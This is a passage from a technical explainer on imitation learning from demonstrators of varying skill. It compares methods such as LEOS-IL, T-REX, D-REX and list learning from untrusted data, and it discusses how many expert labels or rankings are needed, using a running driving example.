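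Step 5 exists because some starting guesses give every demonstrator nearly the same share, which Pan and colleagues treat as a failure. But demonstrators may really be almost equally skilled. If six demonstrators had true shares spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.10, the variance of those shares would be below the threshold and the method would reject the correct answer. If they were all equally skilled, it would keep restarting until it found a difference that doesn't exist.

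### How well it recovered the shares

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a four-legged "ant". They trained a policy with the true reward, then used its final version as the good policy and an early version as the bad one. In the ant task, the good policy earned an average reward of 6,766 and the bad one 1,266. They created six demonstrators by mixing state-action pairs from the two policies in known proportions, with 5,000 pairs for each demonstrator.

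When the shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error was below 0.004 in all five tasks. In the ant task, all six average estimates were correct to three decimal places. When the shares ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the method still put the demonstrators in the right order but overestimated every share. The table gives the estimates, averaged over five runs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
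| True share | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Ant | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Hopper | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.257 |
| Swimmer | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Walker2d | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

In the ant task, the estimated share of good pairs for the worst demonstrator is almost the same as the true share for the best. The network labelled about 11% of the bad pairs as good, which raised every demonstrator's share by about 0.1, so the gaps between demonstrators are still nearly right. This error matters more for choosing data than for ranking demonstrators, because only 52% of the pairs that the network labelled good were good.

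The problem is harder when the demonstrators have similar shares of good behaviour, because their recordings then differ less. The 2018 paper by Lu and colleagues shows how quickly the difficulty grows in a related method, which estimates a classifier's error by weighting two unlabeled sets. Suppose half the items in the target population are positive. If the shares of positive items in the two sets are 0.9 and 0.1, no weight exceeds 0.57. If they are 0.15 and 0.05, the largest weight is 4.75, so chance errors in the data have a much larger effect.

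The narrow-range test also needed more restarts, averaging between 2.8 and 9.8 attempts depending on the task, while one set of starting guesses was enough in every run of the wide-range test. Adding demonstrators helped less predictably. In the ant task, the average error was 0.14 with two demonstrators, 0.06 with four, 0.10 with six and 0.02 with eight.

### What the expert's answers add

The expert's answers in step 6 are the only labels the method uses. In the ant task, Pan and colleagues varied the number of pairs the expert checked from one to nine. With one check, the final policy earned a reward of 5,434 in the wide-range test and 5,810 in the narrow-range test, while with five checks it earned 6,085 and 5,932. They conclude that one check does about as well as five, although the wide-range reward was 11% lower with one.

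One check is enough in the wide-range test because more than 99.9% of the labels are right, apart from a possible reversal of all of them, so a randomly chosen pair would mislead the analyst less than one time in 1,000. In the narrow-range ant test, about 10% of the labels were wrong, so one random check would mislead the analyst about one time in ten, and the majority result of five checks would do so about one time in 130.

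It also matters which pair the expert sees. The network's labels split the pairs into two groups. Nearly all the pairs in the larger group were bad, so asking about one of them would almost certainly settle which group was which. Asking about a pair from the smaller group would reveal almost nothing, because about half of those were good and half bad.

These checks can correct a reversal only if the two groups are good and bad driving. If the method has instead separated motorway driving from town driving, an expert may find good driving in both groups, and reversing the labels wouldn't help.

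### Settings that depend on the true shares

LEOS-IL also needs a value for the target share, and Pan and colleagues use 0.5. In the wide-range ant test, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 gave at least 99.9% accuracy, while 0.1 gave 60%. The choice mattered much more in the narrow-range test. The network labelled every pair bad at 0.4 or below, and only 20% of pairs correctly at 0.6. Its labels were most accurate at 0.45, but the final policy scored higher at 0.5.

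Only 10% of the pairs in the narrow-range test are good, so labelling every pair bad gives 90% accuracy. An analyst without labels couldn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't use it to choose the target share.

The second stage of the method depends more directly on the true shares. The policy trains in the simulator and earns reward for state-action pairs that the network scores highly. Meanwhile, the network keeps relabelling a fixed fraction of the demonstrations as good, starting with the highest-scoring pairs. This raised the proportion of correct "good" labels in the narrow-range ant test from 52% to 98%, but Pan and colleagues had set the fraction to the true average share, 0.1.

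With a fraction of 0.05, the policy did almost as well, earning 5,888 instead of 5,932. With 0.15 it earned 3,663, and with 0.2 only 1,757. The method's estimates average about 0.2 in this test, so an analyst who relied on them would have chosen one of the worst settings. Guessing low is therefore better when the true average is unknown.

### Comparison with ILEED and cloning

Pan and colleagues also compared the final policies with those from behavioural cloning and ILEED. In the wide-range ant test, cloning scored 1,342, ILEED 1,428 and LEOS-IL 6,085. In the narrow-range test, they scored 1,473, 1,377 and 5,932. LEOS-IL did well partly because it could practise in the simulator, while the other two had only the recordings. But practice alone doesn't explain the gap, because GAIL, a standard method that also practises but treats all the demonstrations as expert, scored only 1,387 in the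 wide-range test.

The size of the gap depends on which saved versions of each policy the researchers evaluate. The figures above are averages over the last five. In the wide-range swimmer test, ILEED averaged 17 and LEOS-IL 305, but ILEED's best saved version earned 345. An analyst with an unlabeled pool couldn't identify that version, because doing so requires the true reward. The comparison covers only the policies' performance, so it doesn't show which method estimates skill better.

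The data also favoured LEOS-IL. The researchers built every demonstrator from the same two policies, so the assumption of shared good and bad behaviour held exactly. The two policies behaved so differently that almost every pair could be traced to one of them, which also supplied plenty of anchors. The experiments therefore test whether the procedure can find the shares when the model is right, but not whether the model describes people.

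Even a driver with only one kind of bad habit might not fit the formula. Suppose Anna usually drives well but sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Her recovery might belong to neither the good nor the bad distribution, since a perfect driver would never need it and a bad driver might never manage it. Pan and colleagues note that their formula describes a mixture of samples, which generally differs from the samples a demonstrator would produce by acting. The formula would fit a driver who drove some whole trips well and others badly, if all the trips were equally long.

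### When the recordings leave out the actions

Differences between demonstrators can also reveal actions that nobody recorded, such as pedal movements missing from dashboard videos. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television whose channel keeps changing. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the television may be faulty. If the rate differs between viewers, they must be changing the channel themselves, assuming that who is watching affects the television only through their actions.

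In each state, a demonstrator's distribution of next observations mixes the effects of the possible actions, in proportions set by that demonstrator's policy. Data from a single demonstrator isn't enough to separate the actions' effects from the policy. Suppose a driver's next position is in the left or right lane equally often. The driver may be choosing equally often between an action that always leads to the left lane and one that always leads to the right. Or the driver may be choosing equally often between two actions that each lead to their usual lane only 75% of the time.

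Schur proves that data from several demonstrators can identify both the effects of the actions and the demonstrators' policies, up to the names of the actions. The analyst must know how many actions there are and have at least that many demonstrators, the actions must have distinguishable effects, and the policies must differ enough. If the effects change smoothly from one state to the next, the names stay consistent across states, and a few recorded actions are then enough to tell which is which. The paper proposes a training method based on the theory but doesn't test it. The theory would fail for drivers whose cars brake differently, since the same press of the pedal would have different effects.

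When several explanations fit, Schur chooses the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out, while Blanchard and colleagues choose the one in which the sources are as far apart as possible. Applied to the amber-light table, with good and bad driving in place of the two actions, Schur's rule treats Anna as purely good and Cara as purely bad. The drivers' shares of good driving are then 1, 0.5 and 0, instead of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Schur's rule is right if each source has some demonstrators who draw only on it, and Blanchard and colleagues' rule is right if each source produces some behaviour that no other source does.

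Schur's theory recovers what each demonstrator did, but not how well. From videos alone, without pedal data, an analyst might learn that Anna brakes at amber lights and Ed speeds up. The few recorded actions used to name the hidden actions would identify one of them as braking, but the analyst still wouldn't know whether braking was right.

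## Use a few labels or rankings to settle what the pool cannot

The checks in the earlier sections usually leave some questions about the pool open. Some of these need only one outside judgement and others need thousands, so the analyst should choose outside information to suit each question. The table does this for a pool of forty drivers.

| What remains open | Cheapest information that settles it | Approximate cost |
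|---|---|---|
| Which end of the ranking is the good one | Verdicts on a few decisions | 1 to 5 verdicts |
| Which of two groups follows the right standard | Verdicts on decisions where the groups differ | 1 to 5 verdicts |
| How good the drivers are, when their relative positions are known | The levels of two drivers | 100 scored trips for each of the two |
| How two groups compare when they never met the same states | Recordings of one driver in both kinds of state | No verdicts, if skill carries over |
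| Everything, because the pool failed its checks | Scored decisions for every driver | About 80 per driver to detect a gap of 20 points |

### Reversals and unknown scales

Settling whether a ranking is reversed takes the least information. In the running example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit the recordings exactly as well as 10%, 20% and 40%, and one correct judgement is enough to choose between them. If each examiner's judgement is right 90% of the time, a single judgement misleads the analyst 10% of the time, the majority of three 2.8%, and the majority of five 0.9%. These figures assume the errors are independent, so asking several examiners is safer than asking the same one five times.

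An unknown scale needs two known points, just as a thermometer without numbers needs two known temperatures. In the amber-light example, shares of good driving of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for Anna, Ben and Cara fit the recordings as well as 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125. If every trip is either good or bad throughout, an examiner can score 100 of Anna's trips and 100 of Cara's to estimate each share with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The recordings then determine the shares for Ben and any other driver who mixes the same two kinds of driving. Scoring the two drivers who are furthest apart works best. If the examiner scored Anna and Ben instead, the analyst would have to extrapolate to Cara, and the standard error of her share would be about 11 points.

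Sometimes only one of the two points has to be measured, because guessing always corresponds to 50% on the agreement scale. One driver's measured accuracy then determines everyone else's. In the town where drivers follow a convention that is right in 80% of states, the agreement formula gives A 90% and B 80%. If an examiner finds that A is right only 74% of the time, A's reliability is 0.48 instead of 0.8. Every other reliability shrinks by the same factor of 0.6, which puts B's accuracy at 68%. The same measurement would show if the convention were usually wrong, since A would then score below 50%. This correction works only if drivers depart from the convention at random.

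### Choose cases on which the explanations disagree

An examiner's verdict on a case is useful only if the remaining explanations predict different verdicts, so the best cases to ask about depend on which explanations remain.

To settle the reversal, the best states to label are those where A, B and C all chose the same action. The shared choice is right in 98% of these states if their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, and in 2% if they are 10%, 20% and 40%. States where B and C both chose differently from A are much less useful, because A is right in 60% of them under the first explanation and 40% under the second. If the examiner judges each choice correctly 90% of the time and the analyst goes by the majority of three verdicts, the analyst picks the wrong explanation about 4% of the time using unanimous states and 38% of the time using states where B and C both differ from A.

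When a pool has split into groups, labels are more useful on states where the groups disagree than on states where everyone agrees. In the earlier example with five drivers, A, D and E seemed to follow one standard and B and C another, and the recordings didn't show which was right. When all five agree, their choice is right more than 99% of the time whichever standard is right, so a label there tells us almost nothing about which standard that is. In about 18% of states, A, D and E choose one action and B and C the other. A, D and E are right in 98% of those states if their standard is the right one and in under 1% if it isn't, so one reliable label from such a state is almost enough to settle the question.

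The analyst can calculate the probability under each explanation that an examiner would approve a given choice, then ask the examiner about the states where these probabilities differ most. If a neural network estimates the skills, the analyst can train it from several starting points, keep the versions that fit equally well, and look for the states where their scores differ most.

The same idea reduces the number of labels needed to compare two drivers. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, with independent errors and two possible actions. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If an examiner scores a separate sample of decisions for each driver, this takes about 80 decisions per driver, or 160 in all. If both drivers met the same states, one verdict on the right action scores both of them, and about 81 verdicts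 are enough. But a verdict doesn't help compare the drivers when they chose the same action. They choose differently in 44% of states, and A is right in 73% of those, so about 36 verdicts are enough if the examiner judges only those states.

Labels collected only on states where two drivers differ can't be used to estimate how accurate each driver is. On those states, A appears to be right 73% of the time and B 27%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 60%. To find out whether a driver is good enough, the analyst needs labels on a random sample of that driver's decisions.

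### When every driver needs a score

If the pool has failed its checks, agreement between drivers no longer helps, and the analyst has to score each driver separately. At 80 decisions each, forty drivers need 3,200 scored decisions. Smaller gaps in accuracy require far more, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Telling a driver who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes about 1,100 decisions per driver.

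Comparing every pair also produces false alarms. Forty drivers make 780 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 39 differences even if everyone were equally skilled. If a company only wants a good driver to copy, it can save effort by scoring a few drivers roughly, dropping the worst, and using the remaining verdicts on the rest.

### What rankings add

Ranking whole demonstrations takes less effort than judging every action, and the rankings can also be used to learn what makes some demonstrations rank higher than others. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced a method for this called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state and is trained so that higher-ranked demonstrations collect more reward in total. The method uses the same model that rates chess players,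 with total reward in place of a player's strength. T-REX compares short clips instead of whole demonstrations, which turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training examples. A new policy is then trained to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from a program at different stages of training. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In the best of three training runs, the policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but scored zero in Hero.

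An analyst with a pool could also use the learned reward to score unranked recordings. The researchers checked this by comparing predicted and true scores on playthroughs that were not among the demonstrations. The predictions were accurate in five of the eight games but tracked the true scores less closely in Pong, Q*bert and Hero.

T-REX also tolerated some mistakes in the rankings. In a simulated hopping task, its performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers then asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collecting six answers per pair and using the most common one. The most common answer was right for between 63% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

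A few comparisons can carry a lot of information. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, explain why for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose a driver's goal combines time and fuel. If an examiner prefers a slow, economical trip to a fast one that uses more fuel, this rules out every pair of weights that would favour the fast trip. They prove that if each comparison cuts the range of possible weights at random, k comparisons shrink it by a factor of 2^k, so seven are enough to remove 99% of it. They acknowledge that nobody can sample such random comparisons in practice. Real comparisons often give the same information, as when every trip that saves time also saves fuel.

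### What confidence scores add

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use a different kind of label, a *confidence score*, which is the probability that a state-action pair came from the optimal policy. A labeller scores a small random sample of pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that scoring pairs is easier than giving a good demonstration, because a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to play well.

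One of their two methods, 2IWIL, has three steps:

1. It trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs together.
2. It uses the classifier to predict scores for the unscored pairs.
3. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, giving each pair a weight equal to its score divided by the average score.

The average score is useful by itself because it estimates the share of good pairs in the whole pool. Pan and colleagues' method does badly when an analyst sets this share too high. In their narrow-range test, where the true share is 0.1, an expert who judged 100 random pairs correctly would estimate it with a standard error of 0.03, which is usually precise enough to avoid the worst settings.

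Averaging each driver's scores ranks the drivers correctly but pulls their estimated shares of good driving towards the middle. In the amber-light example, where braking scores 1, cruising 0.5 and speeding up 0, the averages would be 0.62 for Anna, 0.5 for Ben and 0.38 for Cara, while their true shares are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. This happens because each score depends on the kind of moment and not on who was driving.

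Wu and colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots. One-third of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and two-thirds from half-trained ones, and a random 20% of pairs had scores. Their methods performed nearly as well as the optimal policy in most tasks. A version that used only the scored 20% did much worse, so the unlabeled data helped, and adding more of it helped further. Random noise in the scores did little harm in the task where they tried it. However, the scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained on the demonstration data, so the test doesn't show how well people would score the pairs.

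Later comparisons have also replaced the human labels. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) compared several methods on data without confidence scores, so it used each demonstrator's normalised true reward instead. This gives the method of Wu and colleagues the ranking that an analyst with an unlabeled pool is trying to find.

Another approach is to judge the policy that training produces. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) uses a second training objective to evaluate the learned policy, and adjusts the confidence in each demonstration to improve that evaluation. This second objective supplies the outside information about quality. The method still needs some demonstrations that contain useful knowledge, and the demonstrators and the learner must act under the same dynamics, so a van driver's recordings might be unsuitable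 for teaching a small car.

Pan and colleagues describe two more recent methods that try to reduce the number of labels. Learning to Discern, or L2D, combines a small number of quality labels with a learned representation of how behaviour unfolds over time, and aims to recognise good demonstrations across different styles. PAIL learns a reward from people's preferences between pairs of examples, then uses it to give better demonstrations more weight and to add the learner's own good attempts. Pan and colleagues' own method uses expert checks only to correct a reversal, so it depends much more on its assumptions about the pool.

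### Assumptions that stand in for a label

Some methods avoid labels by assuming something about the demonstrators that determines which behaviour is good. Each assumption can be false without any sign of it in the recordings.

One assumption is that most of the demonstrations are good. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, assume that more than half the state-action pairs come from an expert policy. Their method trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from a comparison set, which mixes bad behaviour with the learner's own. The classifier then rewards the learner for behaviour that is more common in the demonstrations than in the comparison set.

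This works as long as the demonstrations contain a larger share of expert behaviour than the comparison set. Suppose half the comparison set is bad behaviour and half is the learner's. As the learner approaches the expert, the expert share of the comparison set rises from zero towards 50%. If the demonstrations are 60% expert, their share is always larger. If they are 40% expert, the comparison set's share exceeds theirs once more than 80% of the learner's behaviour is expert, and from then on the classifier rewards the learner for acting badly. If they are 10% expert, this happens at 20%.

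Pan and colleagues included this method, under the name RIL, in their wide-range and narrow-range tests, where good pairs were not in the majority. In the ant task it scored 102 in the wide-range test and 2 in the narrow-range test, less than a tenth of what plain cloning scored. In a walking task it did better than cloning, scoring 1,187 against 308 in the wide-range test, though their own method scored 3,959. These results don't count against the method when good data is in the majority.

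Another assumption, made by ILEED, is that bad behaviour is random noise. An earlier method by Tangkaratt and colleagues assumed the noise had a bell-shaped distribution. Both methods go wrong when drivers share a bad habit.

A third option is to assume that people improve with practice. Suppose Anna brakes at amber lights 60% of the time in January and 90% in June. If practice has made her better, braking is right. The reversed goal would fit her recordings from both months just as well, but it would mean that she got worse. The assumption can also be tested. If Ed's braking rate falls from 60% to 10% over the same months, he and Anna can't both be improving at the same goal for amber lights.

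Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, make this assumption precise by supposing that each new policy chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value under the previous policy. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and how random the learner's choices are, two successive policies then determine the reward up to a potential, the harmless ambiguity described earlier. In a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while a policy trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible.

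The researchers then replaced the exact policies with 1,000 state-action pairs recorded after each update and tried four kinds of learner, most of which didn't improve in the assumed way. The observer scored higher than the learner in three cases, including 3.95 to 1.76 against a learner that improved in random steps. In the fourth, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs.

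T-REX can use the same assumption in a simpler form. Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations by when a program produced them during its training, counting later ones as better. In most of their tests on simulated robots, this worked about as well as using true rankings. But the program was training on the true reward, so it was very likely to improve.

Two other papers show how much more an analyst must assume to recover the size of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner updates its policy by a particular algorithm, with a step size that the observer knows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that finding good actions requires assuming less, because an observer who copies the learner's latest action in each state does almost as well in total as the learner. To recover the rewards themselves, the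 paper assumes a noisy-rational learner whose reward estimates converge on the truth, and its method uses the rationality parameter and the sum of the rewards over all actions. These two numbers serve the same purpose as the two known points on a scale.

Real drivers may not improve with experience. Someone who has just passed a driving test may brake at every amber light, then start speeding up after a year in a town where everybody else does. An analyst who assumed improvement would conclude that speeding up was right and rank the most experienced drivers highest, despite their worse habits. Even where practice does help, assuming improvement is little help in ranking drivers who stopped changing before the recordings began.

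The last of these assumptions is that adding noise to a policy makes it worse. Brown and colleagues use it in a method called D-REX, which clones the demonstrations and then makes the clone act at random for varying shares of the time. If the assumption holds, the noise levels give a ranking without any human judgement, and T-REX can learn a reward from it. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

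D-REX's assumption requires the clone to be clearly better than a random policy. Suppose the drivers follow a convention that is right in only 20% of two-way choices, and the clone copies it. The clone is right in 35% of choices if it acts at random half the time, and in 50% if it always acts at random. Noise makes this clone better, so D-REX would get the ranking backwards.

In real driving, random steering soon causes a crash, so the assumption is more plausible. The learned reward may then only reflect avoiding crashes, though, which every driver in the pool already does. Brown and colleagues checked for this in the Atari games by training a policy that earned one point for every moment it survived. D-REX outperformed that policy in every game except Pong. But the demonstrations for each task came from a single half-trained program, so the experiments don't show whether the learned reward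 could rank different people.

### Learning with a trusted minority

Even if fewer than half of the drivers are good, the pool may still narrow the possibilities to a short list. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study data in which a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest and the rest could be anything, including deliberately misleading data. They explain that a single answer is impossible at α = 1/2 because the bad half could be a shifted copy of the good half, and nothing in the data would show which half was real.

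Instead, they ask for a list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Suppose ten of forty drivers are good and keep about 2 seconds behind the car in front, while fifteen keep about 1 second and fifteen about half a second. The average, 1.06 seconds, is far from what the good drivers do. But if the analyst assumes that at least a quarter of the drivers are good, each candidate answer needs the support of at least ten drivers, and there can be at most four separate groups of that size. Here there are three, so the list is 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds.

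Bad data can't easily make this approach fail. If it resembles the good data, it shifts the estimate only slightly, and if it is very different, it forms a separate cluster. But the estimate is less precise when the share of good data, α, is small. When most of the data is good, the error in an estimated average is proportional to σ, a measure of how widely the good data spreads. When α is 1/2 or less, the error is proportional to σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors, so it about doubles if α falls from a quarter to a sixteenth.

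A small amount of trusted data can then be enough to pick the right answer from the list. In the example, it takes one recording of a trusted instructor who keeps 1.9 seconds behind the car in front. If each trusted case only rules candidates in or out, a well-chosen case can at best halve the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of cases needed to choose among m candidates to be proportional to log m, so 16 candidates might take about four well-chosen cases. The trusted data consists of examples of good behaviour, so nobody has to judge the other drivers.

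If k trusted examples are enough to learn the task, an analyst who has no trusted examples can draw sets of k examples from the pool and learn a candidate answer from each set. When a tenth of the data is good and k is 3, about one set in 1,000 contains only good examples, so a few thousand draws will almost certainly include one. The list of candidates is too long to be practical unless k is small.

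Later researchers extended the approach to learning mixtures of bell-shaped distributions and to fitting linear relationships, according to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020). That paper also finds that when no examples are clean, even a method allowed to return a list faces serious difficulties. Good drivers make mistakes too, so the clean minority that Charikar and colleagues assume is an idealisation. Good drivers may also use more than one strategy. If five of the ten good drivers followed 2 seconds behind and the other five followed 3 seconds behind, neither group would be large enough to make the list.

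### When labels mislead

Labels help only if the people who give them know what good behaviour is. If the examiners come from the same town as the drivers, they may also believe that speeding up at an amber light is right. They would then approve the drivers who do it, and the labels would confirm the reversed ranking. Asking more examiners from the town doesn't help. If each is wrong in the same 10% of cases, the majority of five is wrong 10% of the time, instead of the 0.9% expected if their errors were independent.

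The online workers in the T-REX experiment may have had this problem. If six workers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the more common answer is right about 91% of the time, leaving out ties. For one game, the most common answers were right only 63% of the time. Either each worker was right only about 55% of the time, or the workers tended to make the same mistakes. To guard against shared mistakes, an analyst can include a few cases whose outcome is known, such as trips that ended in a collision, and check that the examiners judge them correctly.

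Labels can also cover too little of the task. In the earlier example of specialists, A was right 95% of the time on motorways and B 65%, although both were right 80% overall. An examiner who scores only motorway driving would put A 30 points ahead, and more motorway labels would make the analyst more confident in that wrong answer. The labels should therefore come from a random sample of each driver's recordings, or from each kind of road in known proportions.

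The labels may also cover only one level of skill. All twelve Pong demonstrations for T-REX were losing games, and the best ended six points behind. The learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, presumably because the better losses lasted longer, and the resulting policy still lost by two points on average. A ranking of bad drivers may likewise show what makes driving less bad but not what makes it good, so the labelled sample should include some recordings from someone known to be good.
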